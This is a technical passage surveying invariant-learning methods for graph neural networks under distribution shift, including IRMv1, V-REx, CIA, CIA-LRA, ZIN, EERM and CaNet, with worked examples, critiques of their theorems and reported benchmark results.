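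ColoredMNIST has a similar problem. In its high-diversity setting, the rate at which colour and label disagree differs by 0.8 between environments. With two equally large environments, the average rate must then be between 0.4 and 0.6, so colour is a weak predictor of the label in the pooled data. At the other extreme, IRM beat ERM by seven points when $\gamma$ was zero and there was no difference between environments for it to use. Some of its advantage must therefore come from something else, perhaps a general regularising effect. The scores are not comparable with the original Colored MNIST results, since ERM's overall accuracy here was at least 82%.

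### A diversity check before training

Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating diversity before choosing a method. The check has three steps.

1. Train a model with ERM and take the representation from its last hidden layer.
2. For each feature of the representation, compute its correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the lowest from the highest.
3. Take the median of these ranges over all the features.

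If the median is small, they recommend collecting more varied environments before more examples. Between the low- and high-diversity settings, the median rose from 0.12 to 0.45 on ColoredMNIST, from 0.18 to 0.38 on CelebA and from 0.22 to 0.42 on Waterbirds. The 0.12 on ColoredMNIST came from environments with no diversity, so a low positive value does not prove that the environments are informative.

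The individual ranges are often more useful than the median range. In the two-environment citation example with $\overline{a^2} = 9$ and venue averages with mean zero, venue correlates with the label at 0.95 in both environments, so its range is zero. The index has correlations of 0.95 and 0.82, so its range is between 0.13 and 0.14. If a dataset had ten features like venue and one like the index, the median range would be zero, but the individual ranges would still identify the index.

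### When the answer exists but is hard to find

Finding the invariant features may take too much computation, even with diverse environments and enough data. Zhou and colleagues construct problems, some with only two environments, where an exhaustive search finds the invariant direction from a moderate number of examples. They prove that any efficient algorithm that came close to the same answer would also solve a sparse-recovery problem, which involves finding a few relevant features among many. They assume this problem is hard, but do not derive that assumption from better-known ones. Their result depends on the assumption and applies to specially built worst cases.

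In experiments on artificial data, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. The main setting had 20 features, four of them invariant, so there were only 4,845 possible sets to check. Choosing 10 features from 100 would give about 17 trillion, so exhaustive search is impractical for most datasets.

None of these limits comes from work on graphs. The experiments used images or artificial data without edges, and the theory of Zhou and colleagues assumes that examples within an environment are independent, but nodes that share neighbours are not independent. Researchers could compute the diversity check from a GNN's node representations, but message passing would mix each node's features with its neighbours' before the check measured correlations. A change in which nodes are linked could therefore look like a change in the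 features themselves.

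## Why risk penalties can fail on a graph, and aligning nodes of the same class

On a graph, a model has to learn how large a neighbourhood to average over as well as which features to use. Wang and colleagues argue that this extra task undermines IRMv1 and V-REx. Both penalties depend only on the model's losses, which can look balanced across environments even when the model averages over the wrong neighbourhood and uses a spurious feature to compensate. They instead propose class-conditional alignment, which pulls together the representations of nodes that have the same label but come from different environments.

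### Labels that depend on features several steps away

The analysis extends the citation example to neighbourhoods of any depth. Let $X_1$ hold the invariant feature of every node, and let $\tilde A^e$ stand for one round of averaging over each node and its neighbours in environment $e$. The labels and the spurious feature are

$$Y^e = (\tilde A^e)^k X_1 + n_1, \qquad X_2^e = (\tilde A^e)^m Y^e + n_2 + \epsilon^e .$$

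The power $k$ means $k$ rounds of averaging, so a label depends on invariant features up to $k$ steps away. In the citation example, $k$ and $m$ are both 1. The edges can differ between environments, but $k$ must stay the same.

The model is a simplified GNN with one branch for each feature. In every round, each branch has one weight for a node's own value and another for its neighbours' values. When both weights are 1, the round is ordinary averaging. When the neighbour weight is 0, the branch effectively skips the round, so the network can learn how many rounds of averaging to use. The model then combines the branches' outputs, with weight $\theta_1$ on the invariant branch and $\theta_2$ on the spurious one. The ideal solution has $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 0$ and exactly $k$ rounds of averaging in the invariant branch.

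A GCN's depth, by contrast, is fixed by its number of layers. If that number differs from $k$, the GCN can't represent the ideal solution.

### Why the penalties work without a graph

Proposition 2.2 in the paper covers the same data without edges, where $Y = X_1 + n_1$ and $X_2 = Y + n_2 + \epsilon$. For IRMv1, the gradient has to be zero in every environment. With $\theta_2 = 0$, this requires

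$$\theta_1(\theta_1 - 1)\,\|X_1\|^2 = 0 ,$$

and $\theta_1 = 1$ satisfies it whatever the scores are. If $\theta_2$ is not zero, the condition contains terms that change with $\epsilon$, and a single pair of weights can't satisfy it in enough different environments.

For V-REx, the proof shows that the derivative of the variance with respect to $\theta_1$ is proportional to $\theta_2^3$ times a third moment of $\epsilon$. Setting it to zero gives $\theta_2 = 0$ only if $\epsilon$ has a skewed distribution. With symmetric noise, the derivative is zero for every $\theta_2$, but minimizing the variance can still give $\theta_2 = 0$, as in the earlier two-environment example, where the variance was $4\theta_2^4$.

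### The wrong depth needs a different weight in each environment

Now suppose the model averages $s$ times instead of $k$. With $\theta_2 = 0$, the IRMv1 condition becomes

$$\theta_1^2\, \big\|(\tilde A^e)^s X_1\big\|^2 - \theta_1\, \big((\tilde A^e)^k X_1\big)^\top (\tilde A^e)^s X_1 = 0 \quad \text{for every } e .$$

If $s = k$, the two products are equal and $\theta_1 = 1$ solves the equation in every environment. Otherwise, the weight that solves it generally depends on the edges, which differ between environments.

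The three-paper graph shows this. Papers $a$, $b$ and $c$ have venue scores of 3, 0 and −3, and the labels depend on one round of averaging. In environment 1, the edges are $a$–$b$ and $b$–$c$. One round gives 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and a second gives 0.75, 0 and −0.75. In environment 2, the edge $b$–$c$ is missing. One round gives 1.5, 1.5 and −3, and a second round changes nothing.

A model that averages twice therefore needs a weight of 2 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2. The only weight that makes both gradients zero is 0, which predicts 0 for every paper. V-REx also penalises the model that averages twice, although the model ignores the citation index. With $\theta_1 = 1$ and label noise of variance 1, its risk is 1.375 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2.

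The index can then make the risks equal again. For simplicity, suppose each paper's index is its own label plus $n_2$ and $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ has variance 0 in environment 1 and 4 in environment 2. A model that averages twice, with a weight of about 0.80 on venue and 0.23 on the index, has a risk of 0.86 in both environments, because the wrong depth adds error in environment 1 and the noisier index adds enough error in environment 2 to match.

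The invariant rule at the correct depth has a risk of 1 in both environments. The rule that uses the index has a lower risk, which is also the same in both environments. The variance penalty is therefore zero for both rules, so the V-REx objective is lower for the rule that uses the index, however strong the penalty. If the model could only average once, a strong penalty would push the weight on the index towards zero.

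IRMv1 would penalise this rule, because the best scaling factor for its predictions is about 1.69 in environment 1 and 0.96 in environment 2. Another rule that averages twice, with weights of about 1.09 on venue and −0.23 on the index, incurs no IRMv1 penalty. However, its average risk is about 2, so the full IRMv1 objective is lower for the invariant rule.

More varied environments would help V-REx here. The 0.86 rule would have a risk of 1.06 in a third environment that combined the edges of the first with the erratic index of the second. A strong enough penalty would then favour the invariant rule over any rule that averages twice.

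### What Theorem 2.3 claims

Theorem 2.3 shows that on a graph the IRMv1 and V-REx objectives have more than one solution, and that some solutions use the spurious feature ($\theta_2 \neq 0$). It does not establish that every solution does, or that training must find one that does. In the formal versions, which analyse the penalties without the average risk, a "solution" is a point where the gradients are zero. Wang and colleagues prove similar results for covariate shift, where the spurious feature is unrelated to the label.

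According to the proof, training would not correct the depth, even though the aggregation weights are adjustable, because the derivative of the final representation with respect to each aggregation weight equals the representation itself. Once the gradient for $\theta_1$ is zero, the gradients for all the aggregation weights in that branch would also be zero, and nothing would move $s$ towards $k$.

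This step doesn't hold in general. In a round where both weights are 1, doubling both doubles the representation, so the two derivatives must add up to the representation. They can't each equal the representation unless it is zero. A zero gradient for $\theta_1$ therefore fixes only the sum of the two gradients, and training could still shift weight between a node and its neighbours. The proof for V-REx also ends by rejecting $\theta_2 = 0$, which the theorem lists among the solutions.

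The conclusion can still be right, as the three-paper example shows for V-REx with two environments. But the loophole in that example comes from having too few environments, and similar loopholes exist without a graph. A graph makes the problem worse because the environments must also determine the depth.

The theorem also appears to contradict Wu and colleagues, who argued that the variance of the risks is an upper bound on $I(y; e \mid r)$, the information that the environment gives about the label once the representation is known. Wang and colleagues reply that the bound is loose. Looseness can't fully explain this, because even a loose upper bound would make the information zero whenever the variance is zero. In the three-paper example the variance is zero, but the relation between prediction and label still differs between environments, so the bound must fail, at least for squared error.

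In their conference abstract, Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of risk penalties on graphs to message passing, which can obscure causal features among neighbouring nodes. In the full paper, they put more emphasis on the fact that the penalties impose no constraint within a class, and their method adds such a constraint.

### Cross-environment intra-class alignment

The method is called cross-environment intra-class alignment (CIA). It takes pairs of nodes with the same label from different environments and penalises the distance between their representations. If $\phi(i)$ is the representation of node $i$, the alignment loss is

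$$\mathcal L_{\text{CIA}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{e \neq e'}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{c}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{(i,j)}\ \big\|\phi(i) - \phi(j)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $i$ is a node of class $c$ from environment $e$ and $j$ is a node of the same class from $e'$. (The proof uses the squared distance, while the method is described with the plain distance.) In theory, CIA minimises the prediction loss among models with the smallest possible alignment loss. In practice, training adds the alignment loss to the prediction loss with a weight $\lambda$.

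The concept-shift version of the four-class dataset from the first section shows how this removes a spurious feature. Ignore the edges, and suppose the representation multiplies the invariant pair of features by $w_1$ and the spurious pair by $w_2$. For two nodes of class 0 from different training environments, the invariant centres are the same, so only the scatter separates them, and the expected squared distance is 4. The spurious centres are (3, 3) and (−3, 3), which adds 36. The other classes give the same figures, so the alignment loss is

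$$4 w_1^2 + 40 w_2^2 .$$

For the same weight, the spurious pair has ten times the penalty of the invariant pair. Within one environment, its penalty would be no larger than the invariant pair's, so the pairs have to come from different environments.

Theorem 3.1 states that CIA leads to the ideal solution, with $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 0$ and the correct depth. The proof first shows that minimizing the alignment loss requires the spurious branch to have no output. It then shows that, without that branch, the prediction loss is lowest when the invariant branch averages exactly $k$ times. The alignment loss therefore removes the spurious feature, which could compensate for a wrong depth, and minimizing the prediction loss then gives the correct depth.

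The theorem assumes that each class has a stable causal pattern, meaning that its $k$-step pattern of invariant features is the same in every environment. The proof needs this to hold almost exactly. If two nodes of the same class have different invariant representations, setting $\theta_1 = 0$ lowers the alignment loss further, and the proof's equations allow that solution. An exact constraint would then select a model that gives every node the same representation.

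### When invariant features vary within a class

The scatter term $4w_1^2$ shows the same problem. Alignment favours shrinking the spurious features first, but also the invariant ones, and only the prediction loss counteracts this. Lu and colleagues give a more general result for a related method. When pairs are drawn independently from a class, the average squared distance between their representations is exactly twice the total variance of the representation within that class. Alignment therefore penalises all variation within a class, whatever its source.

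*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) raised this objection to class-conditional methods before they were applied to graphs. It shows that aligning by class is insufficient when the distribution of the stable features within a class changes between environments. For example, the shape of a handwritten digit depends on who wrote it, and medical images vary with patients' bodies. The paper's method, MatchDG, starts with random pairs from the same class and gradually learns to match inputs that share the same causal features.

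In a bad case, alignment can remove the wrong feature. Suppose two sub-areas have these venue scores and citation indices:

| Feature | Sub-area A, environments 1 and 2 | Sub-area B, environments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | 1 and 5 | −1 and −5 |
| Citation index | 2 and 1 | −2 and −1 |

Suppose that in new environments a positive venue score still always means sub-area A, but the sign of the index reverses. Between the two training environments, the squared difference within each class is 16 for venue and 1 for the index. With equal weights on the two features, alignment therefore penalises venue, the invariant feature, 16 times as heavily as the index. Both features separate the classes perfectly in training, so the prediction loss would not correct this bias towards the index.

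Another problem is that the alignment loss depends on the scale of the representations. Multiplying every representation by 0.1 and the classifier's weights by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but divides the squared distances between representations by 100. Training can therefore lower the alignment loss by shrinking the representations, without changing which features the model uses.

On the four-class data, Wang and colleagues found that the invariant representation varied less within each class as the penalty weight $\lambda$ increased. After 50 epochs, or passes over the data, the variance within each class was 0.061 with $\lambda = 0.05$, 0.039 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.011 with $\lambda = 0.5$. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to about 25%, the level of guessing, after roughly 50 epochs. By then CIA had removed most of the spurious features, but also the information needed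 to tell the classes apart.

CIA was more accurate when it aligned fewer pairs of nodes, using only those within one step of each other. After 200 epochs, its accuracy was 35.4% in one version of the experiment and 31.2% in another, compared with 25.3% and 25.0% for full alignment. The variance of the invariant representation was also higher, at 0.23 and 0.17 compared with 0.0003 and 0.0002.

### CIA-LRA: alignment without environment labels

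CIA needs environment labels, which node-level datasets often lack. Localized reweighting alignment (CIA-LRA) instead uses the graph to estimate which pairs of nodes differ mainly in spurious features. It has three parts.

The first is a limit on distance. CIA-LRA aligns only nodes of the same class within $t$ steps of each other, where $t$ is usually between 2 and 6. The idea is that spurious features change faster than invariant ones over short distances, so aligning nearby nodes should mainly remove spurious features. On two citation networks, Wang and colleagues found that this pattern held within about five to ten steps, and that distant nodes could differ more in their invariant features. But they didn't measure either kind of feature directly. They took the invariant features from a model trained with V-REx, which may use spurious features according to their own theorem, and the spurious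 features from a model trained to predict the environment.

The second part weights each pair by its neighbours' labels. Let $r_i^c$ be the share of node $i$'s neighbourhood that belongs to class $c$. For two nodes of class $c$ at distance $d$, the weight before rescaling is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{c' \neq c} \big|r_i^{c'} - r_j^{c'}\big|}{d\ \big|r_i^{c} - r_j^{c}\big|} .$$

The numerator measures how much the two nodes' neighbours from other classes differ, which the method treats as a sign of different spurious features. The denominator measures how much the nodes differ in their share of same-class neighbours, which the method treats as a sign of different invariant features.

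Suppose a node of class A has a neighbourhood that is 50% A and 50% B. A second node, two steps away, has 40% A, 10% B and 50% C. The numerator is $0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$ and the denominator is $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, so the weight is 4.5. A third node, also two steps away from the first, has 90% A and 10% B. Its weight with the first is $0.4/(2 \times 0.4) = 0.5$. CIA-LRA aligns the first pair much more strongly because the two nodes have similar shares of neighbours from their own class but very different shares from other classes. A final step rescales the weights to lie between 0 and 1.

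With only two classes, this weighting has no effect. The two shares add up to 1, so the numerator always equals the difference in the denominator, and only the distance remains. The formula also divides by zero for pairs with exactly equal shares, so an implementation needs a safeguard such as a small added constant.

The third part is a learned edge mask, for cases where only some neighbours matter. A second GNN computes a representation $g_i$ of each node and multiplies the edge between $i$ and $j$ by

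$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g_i^\top g_j}} .$$

An edge keeps 88% of its strength if the product $g_i^\top g_j$ is 2, and 12% if the product is −2. The prediction loss and the alignment loss both train the mask, which the model uses in training and testing.

All three parts of the method appear to contribute. The full method averaged 65.4% across four versions of Cora with different shifts. Removing the mask, the distance weighting or either half of the label weighting lowered the average by 1.5 to 2.2 points. Moving the same-class difference to the numerator, so that pairs with different invariant features got more weight, lowered it by 2.7 points.

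Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on a GNN's error in a new environment. The bound grows with the shift in the centres of the spurious features and with the shift in the mix of neighbours from other classes, and CIA-LRA is meant to counter both. But the bound assumes a fixed round of averaging, whereas CIA-LRA changes what the network learns. The paper connects the two with an informal argument that bringing representations closer is equivalent to starting with closer features.

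### Results on the four-class data

The table gives OOD accuracy on the artificial four-class data, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 25%.

| Method | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 33.6% |
| IRM (as IRMv1) | 34.9% |
| V-REx | 33.9% |
| CIA | 37.0% |
| CIA-LRA | 39.1% |

The methods rank in the order the theory predicts. IRMv1 and V-REx barely improve on ERM, CIA gains 3.4 points, and CIA-LRA gains 5.5 without environment labels. But every score is low. A simple classifier using only the two invariant features would classify about 71% of the nodes correctly, since each feature has an 84% chance of falling on the correct side of zero and both must do so. The nodes are connected in a random graph, so averaging neighbors' features probably mixes in features from other classes and hides much of this information.

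The experiment also can't test the explanation in Theorem 2.3, because it used a one-layer GCN, which has no adjustable aggregation weights and so no depth to learn. IRMv1 and V-REx must have failed here for some other reason.

The one-layer network has a separate row of weights for each input feature, so its output can be split into an invariant part and a spurious part. The norm, or size, of the spurious part directly measures how much of the spurious features the network carries forward. Unlike the removal test, this measurement doesn't require feeding the model unfamiliar inputs. Weighting by different-class neighbours reduced the spurious norm under concept shift. It did not remove the spurious features under covariate shift, as expected when they are unrelated to the labels.

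The spurious norm should be compared with the norm of the invariant part. If training shrank both parts to a tenth of their size, the spurious norm would fall by 90%, but the model would rely on spurious features as much as before. This matters for CIA because it shrinks both parts. A better measure of reliance would combine the ratio of the two norms with the classifier's weights on each part.

Depth clearly matters on real graphs. When the experimenters split Cora by node degree to create a covariate shift, an ordinary GCN scored 59.0% with one layer, 58.4% with two and 55.8% with three. CIA-LRA scored 58.4% with a three-layer GCN, so using fewer layers helped at least as much as the new training method. In the concept-shift version, the ordinary GCN scored 62.9% with one layer and 60.2% with three, while CIA-LRA scored 63.7%. On a larger citation network, three or four layers were often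 better than two. Trying several depths is an easy check to make before adding a penalty.

### Replacing the variance term in EERM

Several graph methods penalise the variance of the risks, including EERM, which generates its own environments by editing the graph. If the variance term is the weak point, replacing it with alignment should improve these methods. Wang and colleagues made this replacement in EERM using GAT, which learns a weight for each neighbour.

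The table compares the results with ERM and with CIA alone. Each number is the average over the covariate-shift and concept-shift versions of a dataset. CBAS is an artificial graph with coloured nodes, and WebKB is the university web-page dataset.

| Method | Cora, by degree | Cora, by word | CBAS | WebKB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.3% | 64.1% | 69.9% | 28.6% |
| EERM with variance term | 47.3% | 57.8% | 60.7% | 29.4% |
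| EERM with CIA | 57.3% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 29.5% |
| CIA alone | 59.5% | 65.2% | 71.9% | 33.4% |

The change adds ten points on Cora split by degree and four to five points on the next two datasets, but almost nothing on WebKB. This supports the claim that the variance term was limiting EERM's performance.

Even with CIA, however, EERM is less accurate than ERM on three of the four datasets, and CIA alone is better than the combination on all four. The generated environments seem to hurt accuracy more than they help here. To save memory, the experiments also reduced EERM's generated environments from ten to seven and its adversarial steps from five to one, so the original method might have scored higher before CIA was added.

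### Later versions of the idea

The 2026 method from Lu and colleagues, CGRL, also aligns nodes of the same class without environment labels, and adds a second loss that separates nodes of different classes. For two nodes of different classes at distance $D$, that loss is

$$\max(0,\ \gamma - D) ,$$

so it disappears once they are at least $\gamma$ apart. If every representation collapsed to one point, this loss would be at its maximum, which makes it look like a remedy for collapse. But the method describes the two losses as acting on different parts of the representation, so separation in one part need not prevent collapse in the other. The theory rules out collapse by assuming that the aligned part always keeps a minimum amount of spread.

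In the experiments, removing alignment lowered accuracy with a GCN from 99.1% to 96.6% on a version of Cora with artificial feature shifts, and from 96.9% to 90.8% on Pubmed, a citation network of medical papers. Removing the separation loss lowered it less, to 97.6% and 92.5%. The complete system also reconstructs the graph and reweights features, so these results don't show how well alignment would work alone.

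Comparing every pair of nodes in a class can also take too much memory. A class with 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs, and the number roughly quadruples when the class doubles in size. CIA-LRA ran out of memory on a large citation network in tests by Lu and colleagues, although Wang and colleagues had trained it on a version of that network by sampling part of the graph at each step. For large graphs, CGRL compares each node with an average representation of its class, so 1,000 nodes need only 1,000 comparisons. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a single average may miss variation within a class, especially a diverse one.

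*GraphIFE* (2025) applies invariant learning to a different problem, graphs where some classes have far fewer nodes than others, and cites CIA-LRA among the methods for node-level shifts. Small classes would make alignment within classes harder, because a few nodes from one part of the graph may not be enough to tell which of their shared features are invariant.

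## Training without environment labels

Most node-level datasets have no environment labels, so the penalties described so far have no groups of nodes to compare. Some methods create environments by altering the graph, others infer them from the data, and others penalise features that appear spurious. Each method relies on an assumption that the training data cannot confirm, because two processes with different invariant features can produce the same pooled data.

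### Two explanations for the same data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two yes-or-no features. We can call them venue and citation index, and suppose that each points to one of two equally common sub-areas. The papers come from two equally large environments, and the table gives two possible explanations of how often each feature is right.

| Explanation and environment | Venue is right | Citation index is right |
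|---|---|---|
| Venue is invariant, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Venue is invariant, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Index is invariant, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Index is invariant, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Pooled data, either explanation | 75% | 85% |

The two features make their errors independently. Under either explanation, both features are right for 63.75% of the pooled papers, only the venue is right for 11.25%, only the index for 21.25%, and neither for 3.75%. An algorithm that sees only the pooled data must therefore return the same model in both cases, and that model relies on a spurious feature in at least one of them. Environment labels would distinguish the two explanations by showing which feature's accuracy changes between environments.

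Lin and colleagues prove that for any pooled distribution of this kind, another process generates the same distribution but has different invariant features, including at least one that was spurious in the original process.

They also tested the point on images. In the usual Colored MNIST, digit shape is invariant and colour is spurious. They built a second version with the roles reversed, where colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in every environment. The table gives test accuracy.

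| Method | Uses environment labels | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL infers environments from the behaviour of an ERM model, assuming that this model relies mainly on the spurious feature. The assumption holds in the first version but not in the second, where EIIL discards colour and keeps shape. LfF gives more weight to examples that a simple network gets wrong. Only IRM did well on both versions.

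The impossibility theorem concerns only pairs of inputs and labels, but a graph also has edges. If papers from one environment mostly cite one another, the index will be correct 80% of the time in one region of the graph and 90% in another, and this difference reveals the environments. A method that treats the graph as a collection of separate ego-graphs and labels cannot use this difference, so the theorem applies to it in full.

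### Using a date or a place

Lin and colleagues get round the obstacle with an extra variable $Z$ that carries some information about the environment, such as a date or a location. A learned function $\rho(Z)$ assigns each example to $K$ environments, possibly in fractions. Training then solves

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(w,\Phi) - R_k(w_k,\Phi)\big],$$

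where $R_k$ is the loss on environment $k$'s share of the data. The bracket measures how much a classifier $w_k$ fitted to environment $k$ improves on the shared classifier $w$. The partition tries to make this improvement large, and the representation $\Phi$ tries to make it small.

Suppose venue is invariant in the example above and $Z$ is a publication year that separates the two environments. A classifier that uses only the index is right 85% of the time overall, with a log loss of 0.423. Separate classifiers for the two environments would average 0.413, and the penalty is the difference, 0.01. Venue has no penalty but a higher log loss, 0.562, so the penalty strength $\lambda$ must exceed about 14 for venue to achieve a better objective value than the index. When the environments differ this little, the method can find the right feature only if $\lambda$ is large.

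According to *IENE* (Yang, Pei and Yuan, 2024), the extra variable $Z$ must also add no information about the label once the invariant features are known. If $Z$ were the label itself, each inferred environment could contain a single class, and every feature would look unstable.

### Inventing environments by editing edges

EERM, a method from Wu and colleagues, makes $K$ altered copies of one graph to serve as environments. Each copy has its own generator, which adds and deletes edges. The generators are trained to make the GNN's risk differ as much as possible between copies, while the GNN is trained to keep the risks equal and low.

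1. Each generator holds a table of scores with one entry for every pair of nodes. For each node, it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a fixed number of partners.
2. It flips the edge between the node and each partner, adding the edge if it is missing and deleting it if it exists. The node features and labels stay the same.
3. The GNN makes predictions on all $K$ graphs, which gives $K$ risks and their variance.
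4. Each generator adjusts its scores to favour edits that lead to a high variance. After several rounds of steps 1 to 4, training moves on to the GNN.
5. The GNN's weights take one step that reduces the variance of the risks plus $\beta$ times their average.

An edge either exists or does not, so the variance has no derivative with respect to an edit. Step 4 of EERM therefore uses REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from reinforcement learning. It multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled edits by a reward, so edits with a higher reward become more likely. In Wu and colleagues' algorithm listing, the reward is the variance, but in the text they describe it as the inverse of the loss.

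### What EERM's theorems assume

Wu and colleagues assume that some representation of the ego-graph is both invariant and sufficient, and that the relation between the label and the rest of the ego-graph can change arbitrarily between environments. They prove that a model using such a representation has the lowest possible risk in its worst environment. For any other model, they construct an environment in which the rest of the ego-graph is independent of the label, so using it cannot lower the risk.

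The result therefore holds only if the range of possible environments is very wide. In the linear citation example with $s^2 = 1$, the ERM rule is at least as good as the invariant rule whenever $\epsilon$ is between −2 and 2. If all environments stayed within those limits, the invariant rule would not be the best worst-case solution.

Another theorem states that lowering the average risk in the training objective promotes sufficiency, and lowering the variance promotes invariance. The claim about variance relies on the bound that failed in the previous section's three-paper example. A third theorem states that training lowers an upper bound on the error in a new environment, provided that the representation leaves out the same amount of information about the label there as in training.

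All three theorems concern an objective that compares real environments. EERM also assumes that graphs with edited edges are an adequate substitute, which the theorems do not show. Yang and colleagues object that a generator could raise the variance just by adding different amounts of noise to different copies.

### Why edited edges can miss a shortcut in the features

EERM doesn't change the node features, so a paper keeps both its citation index and its label in every copy of the graph. A model that predicted each label from the paper's own index would make the same predictions on all $K$ graphs, so the variance of its risks would be zero whatever the generators did.

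A GNN usually averages the citation index over neighbours too, so edits affect its predictions. But they also affect predictions from invariant features, while the labels stay the same. In the first section's three-paper graph, the edges are $a$–$b$ and $b$–$c$. The venue scores of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 3, 0 and 6, and their labels are the neighbourhood averages 1.5, 3 and 3. With no noise, their citation indices are 2.25, 2.5 and 3. Suppose one generator adds the edge $a$–$c$ and another deletes $b$–$c$.

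| Rule | Risk with $a$–$c$ added | Risk with $b$–$c$ deleted | Variance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average venue score | 0.75 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Average citation index | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.004 | 0.45 |

The venue rule predicts every label correctly on the original graph. On the edited graphs, its risk has a higher mean and variance than the index rule's, so EERM's objective is lower for the index rule, which uses the spurious feature, at every value of $\beta$. The venue rule does worse on the edited graphs because the labels depend on the original edges. The index rule is more stable because the indices are already averages and differ little between neighbours.

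Flipping one edge is a drastic change to a graph this small, and the comparison could reverse if the spurious feature varied more between neighbours than the invariant one. EERM's assumption is therefore reasonable when edits disturb the shortcut more than the true relation. That could be true of the planted Cora and Photo data, which would be consistent with EERM's smaller drop in the removal test.

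### EERM on four datasets with natural shifts

Wu and colleagues also compared EERM with ERM on four datasets where the shift comes from a change of place or time. One of these, Twitch, has a separate friendship network of the streaming site's users for each region. They trained on the DE network, used ENGB for validation and tested on five others. EERM had the higher ROC-AUC in most cases, by up to 7.0%, across three types of GNN.

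Facebook-100 contains friendship networks from US universities in 2005, and the task has two classes. Each table cell gives ERM's accuracy, then EERM's.

| Training universities | Tested on Penn | Tested on Brown | Tested on Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, Caltech, Amherst | 50.5% → 50.6% | 54.5% → 56.7% | 53.2% → 55.6% |
| Bingham, Duke, Princeton | 50.2% → 50.7% | 50.4% → 52.8% | 50.2% → 53.8% |
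| WashU, Brandeis, Carnegie | 50.8% → 51.5% | 54.6% → 55.2% | 56.3% → 56.1% |

EERM outperforms ERM in eight of the nine comparisons, but neither method gets far above 50%. The largest gain is 3.6 points, which is 7.2% in relative terms, the figure Wu and colleagues give. The standard deviations in that comparison are 5.8 points for ERM and 4.9 for EERM.

Elliptic is a series of Bitcoin transaction networks, and the task is to find illicit transactions in the later networks. EERM's F1 scores were on average 9.6% higher than ERM's with GraphSAGE, a common GNN, and 10.0% higher with GPRGNN, which learns how to combine node features with the graph's structure. Both methods did much worse after a dark-web market shut down during the test period, an event that a model could not have learned to handle from the earlier networks.

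On OGB-Arxiv, a large citation network, they trained on papers from before 2011 and tested on three later periods.

| Method | 2014–2016 | 2016–2018 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, GraphSAGE | 42.1% | 39.9% | 36.7% |
| EERM, GraphSAGE | 41.6% | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| ERM, GPRGNN | 47.3% | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| EERM, GPRGNN | 49.9% | 48.6% | 44.9% |

With GraphSAGE, ERM scored higher than EERM in the earliest period, where the shift should be smallest. In each period, the gap between the two methods on GraphSAGE was smaller than ERM's standard deviation or about the same size, so only the GPRGNN results clearly favour EERM. Switching from GraphSAGE to GPRGNN under ERM raised scores by about five points in every period, more than EERM added to either network.

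### The memory cost of scoring every pair of nodes

Each EERM generator stores a score for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. The table's figures are based on four bytes per score and exclude gradients and other working memory.

| Graph | Nodes | Scores for one generator |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,703 | 29 MB |
| Photo | 7,650 | 234 MB |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 1.6 GB |
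| OGB-Arxiv | 169,343 | 115 GB |
| OGB-Products | 2,449,029 | 24 TB |

With ten generators, the scores for Pubmed alone would nearly fill a 16 GB graphics card. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2024) reports that EERM ran out of memory on both Pubmed and Arxiv with a 16 GB card. The original Arxiv experiment was probably feasible because it hid all papers published after 2010 during training, which left a much smaller graph.

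Zhang and Dai write that EERM ran out of memory on Products, a network of co-purchased goods, but their table gives accuracy scores for EERM and marks two other methods as out of memory. Full score tables for a graph that large would not fit on any single GPU, so any EERM accuracy reported on Products must come from a reduced version of the method or from training on part of the graph.

### CaNet and inferred environments

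The 2024 paper by Wu, Nie and colleagues introduces CaNet, which infers a pseudo-environment for each node instead of generating new graphs. The method is based on the idea that the environment may influence both a node's surroundings and its label. In a university's social network, for example, many users have young friends and many like basketball, so a model may learn to predict the hobby from the friends' age, which would often fail on LinkedIn.

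CaNet's remedy comes from causal inference and goes by the name of backdoor adjustment:

$$p(\hat Y \mid do(G)) = \sum_e p(\hat Y \mid G, e)\,p_0(e).$$

An ordinary model weights each environment by the share of ego-graphs like $G$ that come from it. The adjusted model uses fixed weights $p_0(e)$ that do not depend on $G$. Suppose 80% of university users with young friends like basketball, compared with 30% on LinkedIn. If 90% of users with young friends are from the university and the rest are from LinkedIn, an ordinary model predicts $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75$. With equal weights, the adjusted model predicts 0.55.

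The true environments are unknown, so CaNet learns a substitute in every layer of the GNN. An estimator uses a node's current representation to assign the node a probability for each of $K$ pseudo-environments. The layer has $K$ branches, each with its own weights for message passing, and mixes their outputs in roughly those proportions, with some random noise. The loss is the usual prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on unequal pseudo-environment probabilities. With three pseudo-environments, the penalty is 0 for equal probabilities and about 0.46 for probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

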